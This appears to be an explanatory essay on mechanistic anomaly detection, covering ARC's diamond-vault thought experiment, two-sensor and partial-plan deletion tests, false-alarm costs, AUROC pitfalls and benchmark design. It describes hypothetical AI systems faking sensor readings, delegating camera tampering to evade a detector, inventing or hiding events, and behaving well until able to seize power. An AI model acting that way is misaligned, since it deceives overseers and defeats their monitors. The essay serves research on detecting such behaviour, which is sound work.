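A detector of unforeseen anomalies is useful only if it doesn't flag every unforeseen harmless case. Comparing mechanisms instead of inputs should help, because a model can handle an unfamiliar input in its usual way. In his interview with Xu, Filan asked about an AI journalist covering a coup unlike anything in its training data. Xu hoped a detector would accept the AI's reports if the AI still described what its cameras showed, and flag them if the AI started inventing events or hid the coup out of loyalty to one side.

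### When the defence is new too

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, doubts that a detector can let harmless novelty pass and still flag tampering. In his series of posts *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), he imagines an AI guarding a diamond in a vault, with no nanobots in the trusted set. A robber sends a swarm of nanobots to take the diamond. The AI builds its own swarm and shoots the robber's down, and the diamond drops back into place. The cameras show a diamond because it is there, but the nanobot battle that kept it there is as new as a hacked camera would be. Matolcsi finds it hard to believe that any definition of "the usual reason" would include the battle and exclude the hacked camera.

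ARC had already raised a milder version of this problem in its 2022 proposal. If nobody tries to rob the vault in the trusted set, a detector that can identify tampering may also identify a clever defence as new, and would then flag the defence just as it flags the tampering.

With a looser definition of the mechanism, a detector could miss harmful behavior. Filan pointed out that someone learning chess for the first time still reasons in the same general way as before. But at that level of generality, an AI that behaves well until it can seize power also reasons in the same way throughout.

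According to Matolcsi, his colleagues at ARC agreed that something like the nanobot battle would probably cause a false alarm, but they disagreed about how strange a harmless case has to be to cause one. He expected false alarms whenever a robber used a slightly different drill, while others expected them only for more outlandish events. Since nobody had a working algorithm, he wasn't sure the disagreement was meaningful. In a reply to the series, an ARC researcher listed false alarms among the objections that worried them most, but said Christiano still seemed to think ARC could overcome them.

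### Where flagging everything new is acceptable

In a discussion of his introduction to the subject, Jenner distinguished two uses of a detector. If people can confirm with enough effort that no tampering occurred, they may be able to build a trusted set so broad that flagging everything outside it is acceptable, which could be enough to catch rare, high-stakes failures. In other applications, the detector must generalise from easy trusted cases to harder ones, which requires a further assumption about how tampering differs from honest success.

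For the broad trusted set, Xu described a simple routine in which people inspect each flagged case and, if it proves harmless, add its mechanism to a list of accepted ones. This works if the world changes slowly and people have time to inspect the flagged cases.

Xu's estimate of about one false alarm in a million cases, given a million clean samples, also depends on normal behaviour not involving too many rare mechanisms. If 100,000 harmless mechanisms were each used once in a million cases, together they would account for 10% of normal behaviour. A million samples would miss about 37% of them, so the detector would flag about 3.7% of new cases. Ten million samples would miss almost none.

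### The normal reason for the picture, any reason for the diamond

Xu conceded that a new kind of defence is probably a different mechanism, so he proposed testing a smaller part of the process. The cameras should show a diamond for the normal reason, which is that the diamond is there, but it may be there for any reason.

To locate that part of the process, ARC proposed using two sensors, such as a camera and a pressure plate. Suppose each indicates a diamond half the time. If the readings were independent, both sensors would indicate a diamond a quarter of the time. On the trusted set, both do so half the time, because the same diamond causes both readings. A new defence changes what happens before this common cause, while tampering produces the readings without it.

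The detector searches for a partial explanation that accounts for nearly all the agreement between the two sensors on the trusted set and, separately, for each sensor's reading in the new case. It flags the case if any such explanation does not also predict that the sensors will agree.

If the AI builds a wall to stop a robber, any explanation of the camera's reading must include the fact that the wall kept the diamond safe. Explaining the trusted set already requires a link from the diamond to both sensors. That link also explains why the sensors agree in this case, so the detector accepts the wall.

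The detector can still flag tampering that fakes the readings of two sensors at once. Suppose each sensor gives a false positive once in 1,000 cases, independently of the other. Both do so together only once in a million cases, so an explanation can leave out this coincidence and still fit the trusted set almost perfectly. That explanation can account for each faked reading on its own but not for both occurring together, so the detector flags the case.

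Xu's example has five levers, each costing \$1 to pull. Pulling the first three builds a wall, and each of the other two switches on one sensor. A planner that looks only at the sensor readings will choose to tamper with the sensors, because that costs \$2 and the wall costs \$3. The test should reject the tampering plan and accept the wall, even if the trusted set contains neither.

Harmless improvements to the sensors are harder to allow. An AI that makes cameras more reliable, or helps people interpret their footage, could change the relations that define normality. If people add a sixth camera to five old ones, Xu proposes that the system ignore the new camera until they have collected a new trusted set that covers all six. They could use the old cameras to check that set, as long as they don't upgrade all the cameras at once.

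### Half-finished tampering

Another ARC proposal relies on tampering being fragile. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* explains that real sensor readings agree because they reflect the same world, but faked readings have to be designed to agree. Removing part of that design may therefore make the sensors disagree.

Suppose a predictor takes a list of planned actions and forecasts what two cameras will show. A robber will enter by the door or the window if either is open. An honest plan locks the door and bars the window. A tampering plan lets the robber in and puts a fake picture in front of each camera. The detector deletes a subset of the actions, runs the predictor on the rest, and repeats this with other subsets.

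| Actions kept | Honest plan: camera 1, camera 2 | Tampering plan: camera 1, camera 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Diamond, diamond | Diamond, diamond |
| First only | Empty, empty | Diamond, empty |
| Second only | Empty, empty | Empty, diamond |
| Neither | Empty, empty | Empty, empty |

Carrying out only half of the honest plan fails to protect the diamond, and both cameras show that it is gone. But doing only half of the tampering plan produces a contradiction, so the detector flags it.

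This test doesn't depend on how familiar the plan is. The nanobot defence would pass if every incomplete version of it led either to a safe diamond or to an obvious theft. Unlike Redwood's best method on the vault, the test also doesn't need real examples of botched tampering, because the predictor can simulate them.

Matolcsi thinks the idea may be useful in some cases, but he has several objections. It is unclear how to delete part of a plan written in a form that people can't read. He considers experiments with crude deletions or noise added to the model's activations promising, but they would draw little on ARC's theory of explanations. If the detector instead deletes parts of an explanation, it might remove a fact such as "gravity is constant", and he has no idea whether the predicted pictures would still agree.

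The number of subsets is another difficulty, since a plan with 40 actions has about a trillion. Matolcsi expects an efficient search to solve this. In the example above, deleting one action at a time is enough.

Delegation is harder to handle. An AI might, in a single action, hire someone to fake both cameras. Both cameras show a diamond if that action is kept and an empty vault if it is deleted, so they never disagree. ARC replies that the hired person still has to act to tamper with the cameras, so a method that works without helpers might extend to them. People could also watch for such delegation directly.

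The test can also flag an honest plan if the robber tampers with the cameras. Suppose the robber intends to steal the diamond and fake both cameras, while the AI plans to block the theft and guard each camera. The detector deletes all of the AI's actions except guarding camera 1. The robber then takes the diamond and fakes camera 2, so camera 1 shows an empty vault and camera 2 shows a diamond. The cameras disagree because the robber could fake only one of them, but the detector flags the AI's plan as tampering. Matolcsi reports that ARC acknowledged this weakness and had no solution.

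### Could two mechanisms be impossible to separate?

All these proposals assume that some efficient test can separate tampering from honest success. ARC's nearest thing to a counterexample comes from number theory. To check whether a number $n$ is prime, the Fermat test picks a random number $a$ smaller than $n$ and checks whether $a^n$ and $a$ leave the same remainder when divided by $n$. Every prime passes for every $a$, but so does 561, which is $3 \times 11 \times 17$, because 560 is divisible by 2, 10 and 16, each one less than a factor of 561. Someone who knew only this test could not tell numbers like 561 from primes.

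Better primality tests exist, so this isn't a true counterexample, but nobody knows an automatic way to derive them from the Fermat test. In the same post, ARC guessed there was perhaps a 20% chance that distinct mechanisms can always be told apart efficiently, in a sense strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. If they can't, a detector may have to flag both the fake and the harmless case, or neither.

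ARC has not made this problem a priority recently. *Returning to ARC* (2026), by its new executive director, says the group has spent little time on using the causes of regularities, because finding explanations at all is probably the main bottleneck. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), by one of ARC's researchers, lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional part of the agenda. He writes that nobody has yet turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, though many of his colleagues remain optimistic.

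### What false alarms cost

Even a low false-alarm rate can make a detector impractical when anomalies are rare. Suppose one case in 10,000 is anomalous, and a detector catches 90% of anomalies while flagging 1% of normal cases. In a million cases, it would flag about 90 anomalies and 10,000 normal cases.

| | Cases | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Anomalous | 100 | 90 |
| Normal | 999,900 | 9,999 |

Only one flag in 112 is real. At ten minutes per flag, a person would need about 1,700 hours to check them all. For half of the flags to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 11,000.

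The AUROC does not reflect this problem, because it compares one random anomaly with one random normal case and so stays the same however rare anomalies are. If the scores of normal and anomalous cases follow bell curves of equal width, this detector has an AUROC of 0.995.

A high AUROC can also hide a failure on harmless novel cases. Suppose these make up 2% of normal cases. Detector A gives normal and anomalous cases bell-shaped score distributions of equal width, far enough apart for an AUROC of 0.98. Detector B scores every harmless novel case above every anomaly, and every anomaly above all other normal cases. Its AUROC is also 0.98, because anomalies outscore the other 98% of normal cases.

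| False-alarm rate | Anomalies caught by A | Anomalies caught by B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 72% | 0% |
| 3% | 85% | 100% |

Out of a million cases, detector B flags about 20,000 harmless ones before its first anomaly. Its AUROC is high only because familiar cases make up 98% of the normal data.

Running a second detector on the flagged cases can help. If it has the same error rates as the detector in the first table and the two make unrelated mistakes, 81 real anomalies and about 100 false alarms remain. But if both detectors respond to novelty, they will both flag many of the same harmless cases.

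A harmless shift can also raise the false-alarm rate after the builder has set the threshold. If the threshold accepts 99% of trusted cases and normally distributed scores later rise by one standard deviation, the rate goes from 1% to about 9%. In *Local Sparsity*, AUROC fell after the researchers added harmless but unfamiliar text, which suggests that such shifts matter for detectors that use activations. But AUROC doesn't measure the false-alarm rate at a fixed threshold, which someone deploying a monitor would need to know.

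### Building a fair test

To test whether a detector responds to mechanism or novelty, researchers need normal cases that look strange and anomalous cases that look ordinary. ARC suggested a small simulated world that could provide both. A robot moves around a grid and can push a diamond and rocks of various colours and weights. Two cameras record the colour of whatever is in front of them, and a pressure plate measures the weight on top of it. After 200 steps, a robber wakes up and tries to push the diamond off the grid. A model learns to predict the camera and pressure plate readings from the starting grid and the robot's actions.

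A researcher could divide the test cases like this.

| | Looks ordinary | Looks new |
|---|---|---|
| **Diamond safe** | The robot traps the robber with a familiar arrangement of rocks | The robot uses an arrangement absent from the trusted set |
| **Readings faked** | The robot makes familiar moves that happen to leave diamond-coloured rocks in front of the cameras and a rock of the right weight on the plate | The robot fakes the readings with unfamiliar moves |

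The most informative comparison is between novel honest cases and ordinary-looking fakes. A detector that responds to the mechanism should score well above 0.5 on this comparison, while one that responds only to novelty scores far below 0.5 because it rates the honest cases as more suspicious.

The quirky models in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* could provide a similar test without new training. The existing test uses only hard questions. If it instead compared hard questions for Alice with easy questions for Bob, a detector that responds only to difficulty would score below 0.5, as long as the model still follows Bob's rule on the easy questions.

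The researcher should set the threshold using only trusted data, then report the false-alarm rate for novel normal cases separately. Confirming a low rate takes a lot of data. For example, 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 11,000 requires about 33,000 normal cases with no false alarms.

One benchmark can't cover every kind of novelty. In *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, Jenner and his collaborators recommend using many benchmarks that each isolate one difficulty, and looking for methods that do well on all of them. One such difficulty is the size of the harmless shift between trusted and untrusted cases, which researchers could vary in steps.

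They also suggest using mechanisms that already exist in ordinary language models, which may be more realistic than planted backdoors. For example, a character in a story might give the same wrong answer to a factual question either because the model lacks the correct answer or because it predicts that the character wouldn't know it. A researcher could use cases with one cause as the trusted set, cases with the other as the anomalies, and stories in an unfamiliar style as harmless novelty. Labelling the cases would be hard, since the researcher first has to establish which cause produced each answer.
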